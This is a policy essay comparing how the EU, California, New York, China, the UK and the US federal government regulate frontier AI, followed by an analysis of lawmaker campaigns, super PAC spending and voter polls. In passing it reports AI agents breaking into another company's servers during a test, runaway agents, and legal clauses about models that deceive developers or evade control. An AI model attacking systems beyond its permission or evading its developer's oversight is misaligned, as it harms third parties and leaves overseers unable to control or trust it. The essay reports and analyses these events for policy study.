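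The Act's heaviest fines don't apply to frontier safety violations, however. An EU ban on AI systems that make sexual images of people without their consent took effect on 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). A company could pay more than twice as much for selling a "nudification" app as for failing to assess whether its model helps people build a biological weapon. The difference partly reflects European lawmakers' concerns when they wrote the Act.

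### What the Commission has done so far

The Commission first used these powers in the last week of August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, and Mondaq gives 29 August. The Commission's AI Office asked developers of some of the most advanced models about security, testing by outside experts and monitoring after release. It sent a second set of questions, on copyright and training data, to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content. Recipients of the August requests included Chinese companies, according to Arab48.

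In September a European Commission spokesperson said it was high time for developers to get their most advanced models under control, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported, citing Heise. The Commission is also building secure facilities to test models itself rather than rely on developers' reports.

On 6 November the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' break-ins. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told reporters in Lisbon that the companies had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but that the Commission had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). So it wanted to know how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. Virkkunen added that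 companies sometimes didn't know what their own agents were doing. If she is right, a reporting duty will miss some of the most important incidents, however large the fine for breaking it.

Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that investigations may follow. In late November, almost four months after gaining its powers, the Commission was still requesting information. The US Commerce Department moved much faster, taking two AI models off the market within days. But the Commission asked several companies the same kinds of questions under published articles of a law, and it has a defined next step if the answers are poor.

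The Act may not even cover these incidents. Legal experts disagree, according to Euronews reporting relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), and each side can cite the Act's text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development of a model before it goes on the market, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test. But the article also says that this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions, which may describe this test, since the agents reached another company's servers. The Act's preamble also expects developers to manage systemic risks over a model's whole life. Virkkunen takes the broader view of what the Act covers. If she is wrong, the law will apply to a dangerous model only after the most dangerous period of its testing is over.

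### American states and public safety

California's legislature passed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) in September 2025. A year earlier, Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill that would have made developers build in the ability to shut a model down. SB 53 covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and summarize for the state the catastrophic risks from models they use internally. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

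Developers must report critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which also deals with wildfires and earthquakes, a choice that reflects the public-safety framing. They have 15 days to report, but if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, they must alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

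SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The causes it lists include help with a biological weapon, a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and a model that evades its developer's control. California has therefore written loss of control into a statute without calling it a national security threat. The federal government has set up task forces but has not written loss of control into a statute.

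But SB 53 lets each company write its own framework and decide how much risk to accept. No official approves the framework, no independent auditor has to check it, and nobody can use the law to block a release. A million-dollar fine is at most 0.2% of revenue for a company with at least $500 million in revenue, so the publicity would probably hurt more than the fine.

The definition of an incident is also narrow. A loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury, which the attack on Hugging Face did not. Another clause covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if it does so outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. A developer's lawyers could dispute several of those conditions.

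Much therefore depends on how California applies the law. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, argues that the state's choices will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad. Some evidence already supports this. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, started as a stricter bill that would have barred the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes that brought it close to California's law. New York's law still goes further on some points. It sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, allows fines of up to $3 million for repeat violations, and creates an office in the state's financial regulator. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law.

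These laws might not last, because federal prosecutors have a standing instruction to challenge state AI laws and Congress could override them with a national standard. The campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) organised a letter in which it and other organisations asked Senate leaders for binding federal standards that leave states free to go further. They warned the Senate against removing strong state laws "in exchange for weaker federal standards". The signatories range from Consumer Reports to the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank.

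A national security label could make that trade more likely, because national security is a natural argument for moving AI policy from the states to Washington, as in Arnold and Amdur's case for control by Congress. If Congress overrode the state laws without requiring at least as much itself, the country would have fewer binding safety rules than it does now.

### China's broad idea of security

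China looks like the best evidence that a security framing and binding rules go together. Since 2014 Xi Jinping has promoted a "holistic" concept of national security that covers politics, the economy, culture, society and technology as well as defence. China also began regulating AI early, with binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022, on synthetic media in January 2023 and on generative AI that August.

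China's generative AI rules require providers to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, harms national security or damages the country's image. A provider whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend a service. Since September 2025, providers have also had to label AI-generated content.

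These are binding safety rules in the Chinese sense of *ānquán*, but they mostly concern what a chatbot tells the public. The standard that companies use to prepare for the security assessment lists 31 risks. Most of them involve forbidden political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct, or violations of others' rights. The list has no category for a model that escapes its developer's control. None of China's main binding AI rules up to 2025 requires a frontier developer to test whether a model could escape control or help someone make biological weapons.

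Chinese officials do discuss those dangers. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee updated in September 2025, covers loss of control and the use of AI to build weapons, but it is voluntary. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law that took effect in January 2026 calls for stronger monitoring and assessment of AI risks. That gives regulators a general mandate that could support specific rules later.

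The generative AI rules also apply only to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover armies, or companies and laboratories that use a model internally. If a Chinese company had been testing OpenAI's agents, the agents would not have breached these rules, although ordinary hacking laws would still have applied.

China's experience suggests that a government that puts security first will write binding rules against whatever it considers a security threat. For the Chinese leadership, that has mainly been uncontrolled information, rather than the uncontrolled AI that usually concerns campaigners who want AI treated as a security issue.

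### Counting what governments mean by safety

In *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, Guo and Zhang (2026) tried to measure such differences with a semantic network, a map of which words occur near each other. They collected official texts from 2023 to 2025, including the AI Act, Biden's executive order and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They treated set phrases such as "high risk" as single terms and moved a window 15 terms wide through the texts. They linked two terms if the pair shared a window more often than chance would predict.

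They scored the links with a standard statistic called normalised pointwise mutual information:

NPMI(x, y) = ln[ p(x, y) / (p(x) · p(y)) ] / −ln p(x, y)

Here p(x) is the share of windows that contain term x, and p(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. The score is 1 if the terms always occur together and 0 if they occur together only as often as chance predicts. Guo and Zhang also calculated which terms were best connected in each network.

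In the European texts, the closest neighbour of "safety" was "health" (0.517), and the most influential terms described how officials certify products. In the American texts, the closest neighbours were "robustness" (0.383) and "reliability" (0.342). In the Chinese texts, *ānquán* was the best-connected term, and its closest neighbour was "stability" (0.242). Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments mean different things by "safety". The EU regulates AI as a product that officials can certify, the United States as a system that engineers can improve, and China as infrastructure that must not disturb social order.

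This fits the laws described above, but the American result is much weaker than it looks. In Guo and Zhang's counts, "robustness" and "reliability" each occur in only 15 American windows. If the window moves forward one term at a time, a single mention of a word falls into 15 windows, so the American finding about what safety means may rest on one mention of each word. The European result is stronger, because "health" occurs in 975 windows. "Stability" occurs in 135 Chinese windows, which would be about nine mentions.

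The study also provides little information about frontier AI. Most of the AI Act deals with high-risk uses such as hiring or medical software, so its text mostly uses the language of product certification. Developers of general-purpose models deal directly with the AI Office instead of going through that certification. The American texts predate the Trump administration's actions in 2026.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that official texts describe how governance should work, which may differ from how officials enforce it. Their conclusion that aligning the three systems would be prohibitively costly needs evidence of how officials enforce the rules. Countries with very different legal traditions already share technical rules for aircraft and shipping. Word counts can't show whether sharing rules for AI would be harder, or whether a security framing produced any particular rule.

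### Britain has the priority but no statute

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models" (quoted in oliritchie's *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*). Two and a half years later, Labour is still in government and has not introduced the promised law.

Andy Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, has since given the issue much higher priority. In September he acknowledged "risks to national security" from AI in the House of Commons, according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. On 30 November he told the Liaison Committee, a group of senior MPs, that AI was approaching a tipping point where it could improve itself without human direction. Besides announcing the Cabinet committee and the G20 plan, he ordered a review of every government department's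 cyber defences, after an attack that officials suspect was AI-enabled disrupted the Department for Work and Pensions. The Budget also added £500 million for frontier AI testing, cyber defences, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, according to the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026).

Burnham based the warning on a letter he had received the day before from the heads of AISI (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). They believed that, on the current course, AI capabilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control them, but said they "remain highly uncertain" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*). They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more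 capable systems.

Inc. Russia gives the fullest summary of their evidence. In August, Claude did most of the work on 26% of Anthropic's research tasks under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. At OpenAI, the average researcher was directing AI agents that did the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour days of work each day, up from about half a day at the start of the year. De Zoete and Burnikell worry about this even if AI never does all of the research. If AI systems produce more code and experiments than people can check, companies will use other AI systems to check them, and the mistakes those systems miss could carry over into the next generation of models.

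The two directors listed several reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power or training data could slow progress, and AI systems are still poor at interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures are the companies' own estimates, which AISI can't fully verify. A company preparing to raise money has some reason to exaggerate what its AI can do, although one facing regulators may prefer to understate it.

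This uncertainty is a good reason to make disclosure compulsory. De Zoete and Burnikell observed that companies use their strongest models internally for months before release, and that outsiders often can't check whether developers keep to their own risk limits. But the remedy in the letter is a set of draft voluntary standards. The AI Security Institute had taken the same position in October, when its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) stated that the institute was "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers". That is a sensible position for a testing body that depends on companies' goodwill, but it leaves ministers to impose requirements, and they haven't done so.

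The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said in the autumn that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill", because Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already. It lacked the data centres to build one, he argued, and its copyright law made training a frontier language model illegal. Breese (2026), in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, put this to lawyers. John Buyers of the firm CMS thought Narayan was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a lawsuit from the owners, which is different from a ban, and one that buys licences can train lawfully. British copyright law also does little about training abroad. Getty Images dropped its claim over Stability AI's training of an image generator because it had no evidence that the training took place in Britain.

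The government does intend to pass the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It will oblige essential services, data centres and managed IT providers to report serious attacks within 24 hours, with tougher fines for failing to comply. This should better prepare the victims of an AI-enabled attack, but the bill places few duties on the company whose model carried it out. Narayan's promised amendment on loss of control would narrow that gap. In the House of Lords, Lord Tarassenko has proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI, and Lord Birt wants a single regulator for cyber resilience, which the government opposes, according to Mondaq.

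Stuart Harvey, who runs a data company, suggested in ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* that Britain should make transparency a condition of operating there. The EU already does roughly that, without a prime minister in charge of the policy. Britain has made AI a higher political priority, increased funding and built a respected institute, but its strategy also depends on turning that priority into law. Burnham has been in office for less than five months, so it would be unfair to conclude that he won't do so.

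### Comparing the cases

| Jurisdiction | Main framing | Binding rules for frontier developers | Enforcer | Maximum penalty | Security exemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Product safety, fundamental rights, single market | Risk assessment and reduction, model evaluation, incident reports, cybersecurity | European Commission, through its AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher; recall of the model | Yes, for AI systems used exclusively for defence or national security |
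| California and New York | Public safety | Published safety framework, incident reports | State attorneys general | $1 million per violation in California; $3 million for repeat violations in New York | California's definition of catastrophic risk leaves out lawful federal activity |
| China | Holistic national security, including social stability | Content controls, security assessment, algorithm filing, labelling; nothing specific to catastrophic risk in the main rules up to 2025 | Cyberspace Administration of China, with other ministries | Suspension of the service; fines under other laws | Uses that don't serve the public fall outside the generative AI rules |
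| United Kingdom | National security and growth | None specific to frontier AI | None; AISI tests with companies' consent | None | Not applicable |
| United States, federal | National security and technological lead | Export controls on foreign access; no safety standard | Commerce Department | Fines and up to 20 years in prison | Not applicable, since there is no safety law |

The EU and California both adopted binding rules for frontier developers without first treating AI as a national security priority, so that status is not necessary for binding rules. It isn't sufficient either, at least over a period of months, since Britain and the US federal government gave AI that status without adopting binding rules in that time.

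Five rows can't show whether security status makes binding rules more likely, because the jurisdictions differ in too many other ways. The EU had no legal route through national security and a long habit of regulating products. It also has few frontier developers, so strict rules cost its economy less. California is a useful check on that last explanation, because it is home to most of the leading American companies and regulated them anyway, although less strictly than the EU. New York then borrowed from California, so the two laws are closer to one case than two. A fair test would also need to include the many countries that have neither treated AI as a security priority nor passed any rules.

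The comparison provides even less evidence about strict controls. No jurisdiction in the table requires a licence to train a frontier model or lets a safety official halt a training run. The EU comes closest with its power to recall a model, which it hasn't used. Supporters of the security route can therefore still argue that ordinary politics can deliver transparency laws but not licensing or a ban. They may well be right, but no government has yet introduced licensing or a ban by either route.

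## How is political consensus built, and what blocks it?

People who want licensing or a ban usually say that such rules need agreement across parties. They can mean very different amounts of agreement, so it helps to separate four stages:

1. **Signatures:** individual lawmakers put their names to a statement.
2. **Leadership:** the leaders of the main parties adopt the position.
3. **Law:** the legislature passes it.
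4. **Survival:** the law outlasts a change of government.

A lawmaker can sign a statement with little effort or political risk, but a party leader who adopts the same position has to find time for a bill and take on the companies that dislike it. Legislation doesn't have to begin with a campaign for signatures, since the EU passed its AI Act without one. In Britain, though, campaigners have deliberately started by collecting lawmakers' signatures.

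### 125 signatures

ControlAI began approaching British lawmakers in December 2024, without any contacts in Parliament. Its three-paragraph *Campaign Statement* opens by noting that Nobel Prize winners, AI scientists and heads of AI companies have called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. It then praises specialised AI for science and medicine, and adds, "Superintelligent AI systems would compromise national and global security." It ends by calling on Britain to keep its promise of "binding regulation on the most powerful AI systems".

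The statement is cleverly drafted. The promise comes from Labour's manifesto, so a Labour MP who signs is only asking the government to keep it. A Conservative who dislikes regulation can sign because of the line about security. The statement doesn't mention a ban, although ControlAI wants one. Signatures don't indicate why people signed, so the campaign can't show that the security argument persuaded them.

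By 5 May 2026, sixteen months after ControlAI's UK campaign began, 125 lawmakers had signed. In an evaluation on the Effective Altruism Forum, lgonza and a co-author report that 93 of them sat at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish legislatures. About three ControlAI staff worked on the campaign in Parliament. They held more than 160 meetings, and about 48.5% of the politicians who weren't already supporters signed after a briefing.

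The evaluators belong to Torchbearer Community, a group that collaborates with ControlAI and some ControlAI staff helped found. ControlAI also commented on the evaluators' draft. The evaluators disclose all of this and invite criticism, but much of their data comes from ControlAI, and they conclude that ControlAI deserves more funding.

The conversion rate is less impressive than it sounds. At that rate, 160 meetings would produce about 78 signatures, so dozens of the 125 must have come some other way. The evaluators exclude anyone who signed by email or before a meeting started. They also can't include politicians who refused to meet, and lawmakers who find the subject absurd probably refused. ControlAI therefore shouldn't expect half of the remaining MPs to sign if it reaches them.

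The campaign was still fast. lgonza and the co-author estimate its pace at about 94 lawmakers a year, compared with about 45 for Zero Hour, a small climate campaign they consider the closest match. Zero Hour had the advantage that Parliament had already legislated on its issue. The evaluators could find only one sitting legislator anywhere, the American congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a public statement on extinction risk from AI before ControlAI started.

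### How a petition became the Climate Change Act

A more useful comparison is the Big Ask, a campaign that Friends of the Earth launched in May 2005 with the singer Thom Yorke. It called for and won a law binding the government to cut carbon emissions, which no country had when the campaign began.

| | ControlAI's UK campaign | The Big Ask |
|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2024 | May 2005 |
| Staff working on Parliament | About 3 | About 10 to 20 |
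| Public pressure | More than 10,000 emails from UK subscribers | About 200,000 people wrote to their MPs |
| Lawmakers | 125, including 32 outside Westminster | 412 MPs, or 64% of the Commons |
| What they signed | A public statement calling for binding regulation | An early day motion, which MPs can sign but rarely debate |
| Government bill | None on frontier AI by December 2026 | Announced 18 months after launch |

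The evaluators treat signing an early day motion as a smaller commitment than signing ControlAI's statement. That may be true for a Conservative, but I doubt it is for a Labour MP whose party had already promised the regulation. Support also differed in scale, since nearly two-thirds of the Commons backed the Big Ask and roughly 7% backed ControlAI. Ministers can ignore a group that small, particularly if many of its members sit in opposition.

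The Big Ask also reached party leaders quickly. David Cameron, the new leader of the Conservative opposition, publicly backed a climate bill in September 2006, when he wanted voters to see his party as modern and green. Labour didn't want to look less green, so it announced its own bill that November. Parliament passed the Climate Change Act almost unanimously in 2008.

ControlAI has no equivalent of Cameron yet. It has valuable signatures from several parties, but no leader of a main British party has tried to win votes by promising tougher rules on frontier AI than a rival. Its public campaign is also small. The evaluators estimate that those 10,000 emails produced only 5 to 10 signatures, and they acknowledge that the campaigns that changed the law had also built public support.

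The Climate Change Act outlasted changes of the governing party in 2010 and 2024, but in October 2025 the Conservative leader Kemi Badenoch promised to repeal it. Near-unanimous support didn't settle the matter permanently, but it protected the law for about 17 years, which would be a very good result for an AI law.

Support in a single party is even more fragile. The Conservative Environment Network spent 15 years building a caucus of more than 130 Conservative MPs, which fell to 49 at the 2024 election. A campaign that had put the same effort into several parties would have lost some supporters and gained others.

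### From a statement to a ban

ControlAI's supporters in Parliament have asked for steadily stricter controls on AI. In December 2025 Alex Sobel argued for an AI bill in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation*, with AISI as the likely regulator and rules limited to the most powerful systems. In March 2026 he and 11 co-sponsors from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru, the Welsh nationalist party, proposed an amendment to the government's cyber security bill. It would let a minister order a data centre or an AI system to be shut down in an emergency. By September he wanted to prohibit superintelligence.

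Sobel introduced that bill on 8 September under the Ten Minute Rule, which gives a backbencher (an MP who isn't a minister or an opposition spokesperson) a few minutes to argue for a new law. ControlAI drafted the bill, according to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?*. The bill would also restrict "precursors", resources someone could use to build superintelligence.

According to Mondaq, the bill's ban covers any AI system that could seriously harm Britain's national security because it can neutralise, displace or get around the human authorities concerned. This answers the complaint that nobody has defined superintelligence in law, but a developer might not know whether a system fits the definition until after building it. The bill presumably controls precursors for that reason, and much of its effect would depend on how a government used those controls.

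Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers wrote to Andy Burnham in support, asking him to form a coalition of willing countries against what they called a "national and international security threat". *More than 70 UK lawmakers ask Burnham to back a superintelligence ban* (Stan, 2026) cites the Guardian's count of 15 former ministers among the signatories, who also included Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service. They came from Labour, the Conservatives, the Liberal Democrats and the Scottish National Party, among others. Several, including Butler and the Labour MP John McDonnell, had also signed ControlAI's statement. So a good number of lawmakers, not all of them from the fringes of politics, were willing to go beyond regulation and support a ban.

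The government replied that the bill was not the right approach. BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*, summarising the Guardian, adds that the government was exploring future interventions. On 28 September Lord Wood of Anfield, answering a question in the Lords for the Foreign Office, restated the policy that existing regulators oversee most AI at the point of use. That works for a hospital's diagnostic software but does nothing about a model that escapes while its developer is still testing it, because nobody is using it yet.

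A bill like Sobel's has almost no chance without government support. Ministers control most of the time in the Commons, so backbenchers mainly use such bills to attract attention, as Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* explains. The same article reports that the government had also rejected the idea of a "kill switch" for AI models.

Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, obtained a debate on 19 November, the first on regulating advanced AI in the Commons chamber. He planned to ask for binding rules and for Britain to use its G20 presidency to negotiate internationally, according to *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026). Eleven days later, Burnham made AI the main aim of that presidency. In December his AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, told Times Radio that he was "incredibly worried"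 about the possibility of human extinction (LBC, *AI minister says he’s worried about risk of human extinction*).

ControlAI can't take all the credit for this, because Burnham also had to consider a letter from AISI, a cyberattack on a government department and a summer of runaway AI agents. But a minister who says he is incredibly worried about extinction has accepted the opening premise of ControlAI's statement. Almost no politician would have done that in public two years earlier. The government is now much more willing to acknowledge the danger, but it has made very little progress towards binding rules for frontier developers.

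### Who gets to see ministers?

Access to ministers may be part of the explanation. The evaluators reviewed official records of ministers' meetings from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. They counted at least 530 meetings about AI with companies and other pro-AI organisations, and about one with ControlAI. The technology department alone held 314, or roughly five a week, and industry outnumbered everyone else by 8.7 to 1.

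These numbers come from campaigners, nobody independent seems to have checked them, and they aren't fully consistent. The ratio implies about 36 meetings with people from outside industry, but elsewhere the evaluators give 28, compared with 37 for Google and its AI lab DeepMind. An error of that size would not eliminate the imbalance.

Technology ministers need to meet AI companies because part of their department's job is to attract investment, so a meeting isn't evidence of improper influence. ControlAI also saw few ministers partly because it chose to spend its time on backbenchers. The figures still matter because ministers decide whether a bill gets written, and a technology minister hears from the industry every working day, while a backbencher might hear about AI once, from a ControlAI adviser.

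A broad coalition can also hide disagreements that come out once somebody has to write a policy. In *Should AI be formally recognized as a national and global security threat?*, Ahmed (2026) asked Luciana Berger, a Labour peer who leads ControlAI's push for formal recognition of the threat, what success would look like. She wanted superintelligence recognised as a threat, with guardrails, as well as "serious and significant investment in UK sovereign AI capabilities". Both goals are reasonable, but a government could easily fund British AI, call that a response to a national security threat, and leave out the guardrails.

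### Congress gets alarmed

In the United States, political alarm about AI rose suddenly. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September, weeks after investigators published their reports on the Hugging Face attack. Within days, dozens of members of Congress were promoting proposals to regulate AI models, according to *Congress Is Suddenly Waking Up to the AI Doomsday Threat*, a Wall Street Journal report published by Hindustan Times. One policy adviser told the Journal that most politicians had never heard from an AI researcher before.

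Some of the support crossed party lines, which would be rare on almost any other subject. Ted Cruz, a conservative Republican who chaired the Senate committee responsible for technology, said he hoped to make progress with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill about catastrophic risks. "This is scary stuff," he said on television. Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, each wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face attack. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican close to Trump's wing of the party, proposed a special session of Congress on AI.

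The lawmakers agreed that something was wrong but disagreed about what to do. Klobuchar's bill dealt with nuclear and biological threats. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, wanted a new federal agency like those for nuclear energy and aviation. Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence, and he and Congressman Greg Casar later proposed a bill to do so, according to Global News' *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed in U.S. as rogue agent concerns ramp up*.

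Disagreement over what the rules should be can block a bill even when a majority wants one. Suppose 65 senators want new rules, but 25 of them want a ban and consider testing a distraction, while the other 40 want testing and think a ban is extreme. Neither proposal gets 60 votes. Someone has to persuade the supporters of a ban to accept testing as a first step, which is easier if they believe further steps will follow.

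Partisan suspicion began to return within the same week. Cruz and David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, shared posts asking whether Coxon had coordinated with nonprofits that fund liberal causes. Coxon said the decision to leave was his own. Cruz seems to have feared the danger but distrusted Coxon, as did many Republicans.

Trump's opposition makes this harder. He has said he favours kill switches and other steps to keep AI safe, but he has also warned that burdensome regulation could make America lose the race. If he vetoed a bill, many Republicans would have to vote against their own president to override him, on an issue he calls a national priority. Calling AI a national security issue doesn't help campaigners much here, because Trump does the same to argue for the opposite policy.

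### Companies that ask for rules

On 9 September OpenAI called for mandatory national rules, as Reuters reported in *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026). Its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the policy window was open and added, "We intend to use it." In November Dario Amodei followed his essay on slowing AI down with a second part on legislation. According to IBTimes UK, his principles included risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators, and measures to manage the pace of frontier development.

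Industries rarely ask for this, and people have interpreted the request in several ways. Taylor Budowich, a former Trump adviser who runs a group supporting the president's AI agenda, called the demands "naked political activism". Some of the industry's allies suggested that September's warnings were a campaign to help Democrats propose strong regulation. But by then the Republican senators Hawley and Cruz were asking questions of their own, so the warnings had clearly reached beyond one party.

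People often suspect that a company asking for regulation wants to burden smaller competitors. An audit that OpenAI could easily afford might use up the money a start-up needs for its first hire. This risk is real, but lawmakers can deal with it fairly easily by applying the rules only to companies above a certain size, as California did with its $500 million revenue threshold. A company that mainly wanted to hurt small rivals would presumably oppose such thresholds.

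Companies' responses to specific rules are more informative than their general support for oversight. The Journal reported that OpenAI and others publicly welcome oversight but have at times privately warned against steps they consider too burdensome. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave $25 million to a political group that wants light regulation, then withdrew a planned second donation of the same size after a backlash from OpenAI employees. The money was his and not the company's, but a member of Congress could reasonably wonder whether the donation or OpenAI's public statements better reflect the company's position.

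Anthropic's position is more consistent. In the elections it backed a group that wants stricter rules, and on 30 November Amodei announced a six-week delay to the next stage of its latest model to strengthen safety, the Associated Press reported. A delay is a sacrifice for a company, so it is better evidence of sincerity than an essay. Anthropic may still prefer rules that suit it, but lawmakers can use its support without settling that question, as long as somebody else writes the bill.

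### Money and the fight over state laws

Two networks of super PACs, American campaign groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections, fought over AI in the 2026 midterms. Leading the Future, backed by the investor Marc Andreessen and Brockman, wants light federal regulation. Public First, backed by Anthropic and Amodei, wants stricter rules. Public First said it spent more than $63 million, while Leading the Future spent at least $54 million, according to *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV Profit.

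By these figures, the safety side spent slightly more than its industry-funded opponents, although much of its own money also came from the industry. Both sums were small next to Elon Musk's $445 million. The Straits Times' *US midterms* reports that many of the biggest donors got little in return.

Win rates are not very informative. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates and 41 won, but it spread its money over many safe seats. Ten of Public First's 17 candidates won. The race both sides cared about most was a Democratic primary in Manhattan, where Leading the Future spent $8 million against Alex Bores, who wrote New York's AI law. Bores lost, although Public First spent $15 million supporting him.

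Defeating Bores may have been a mistake. A campaign like that is meant to frighten other politicians, but according to Bloomberg this one also mobilised supporters of AI safety. Brockman withdrew his second donation amid the backlash to the race, and Ron Conway, the only Democratic donor the super PAC had named, distanced himself from it in October. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reported that by the end of that month AI super PACs were changing tactics because of a backlash from both parties.

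The networks' main policy dispute is whether a federal law should override state laws. Leading the Future supports a single national framework, while its opponents want states to keep the right to set their own safeguards, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which repeats TechCrunch's reporting.

The dispute over whether federal law should override state AI laws is probably the hardest obstacle to a compromise in Congress, because state laws are each side's best bargaining chip. AI companies have a strong reason to accept a federal law if it frees them from fifty different sets of rules. Safety groups have an equally clear reason to refuse unless it is at least as tough as California's and New York's laws. Congress could limit some of the states' powers in exchange for real federal audits and penalties. But companies can wait if they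 expect weak federal rules, and so can safety groups if they expect more states to legislate.

The dispute doesn't follow party lines neatly. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertising to support Byron Donalds, a Republican, in his successful campaign for governor of Florida. He then came out in favour of state AI rules that the group's funders oppose.

### What the midterms changed

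Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress in November. When they take over the committees in January 2027, they will be able to hold hearings and demand documents. Senator Ed Markey promised so many subpoenas that technology companies would have to "plant new forests" (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, *Dems made Big Tech a foil*). Before the election, House Democrats had discussed a select committee on AI with their leader, Hakeem Jeffries. Such a committee would bring the issue closer to the party's leadership than it has ever been.

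The new House will also have members who know how to write an AI law. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's AI law, both won seats with help from Public First. Their drafting experience matters because many AI bills have failed when nobody could agree on what a key term meant.

Votes for an AI law are still hard to find. Jesse Hunt, a spokesman for Leading the Future, said after the election that AI regulation can't pass without 60 votes in the Senate. He's right, though he has an obvious interest in saying so. Landes reports in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control* that the bills to ban superintelligence were still in committee after the election, and that the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari demanded a pause, a new cabinet department and a permanent ban all at once. Such a proposal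 is unlikely to attract the Republicans it would need.

AI regulation could also become a Democratic cause, since dozens of Democrats won after campaigning against the technology industry. That would gain it votes now but lose some of the cross-party support that would help it survive a future Republican government. The coalition's Republican side has become weaker because several Republicans backed by an affiliate of Public First lost.

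Public First is trying to prevent this. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, leads it with Chris Stewart, a Republican. It supported Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican who has introduced a bill on nuclear-related risks from AI, among other candidates. Carson expects politicians of both parties to criticize technology by 2028. The best evidence for his view is that some of the candidates Leading the Future funded now want guardrails too. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of the group's main beneficiaries, said AI could cure cancer "but it could also destroy our kids".

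### What voters are worried about

Two-thirds of voters in NBC's exit poll said AI will harm society more than it will help. In exit polling cited by the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*, 56% called AI and data centres "crucial" or "a major factor" in how they voted.

The wording of these questions limits what campaigners can conclude from the results. Someone who fears for their job and someone who fears extinction would both say AI will do more harm than good. The 56% figure covers AI and data centres together, and many voters dislike data centres because of electricity bills and noise. Neither question was about whether the government should license frontier AI, or whether people would accept a slower economy or a smaller lead over China in exchange.

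Local votes have the same problem. Landes cites a count of about 33 successful measures to restrict data centres, and Bloomberg's figure is 43 cities, but someone who votes against a noisy data centre next door hasn't endorsed a ban on superintelligence. AI clearly helped some Democrats in this year's midterms, but its effect is easy to exaggerate. The president's party usually does badly in midterms, and these took place amid anger over the cost of living and a war with Iran.

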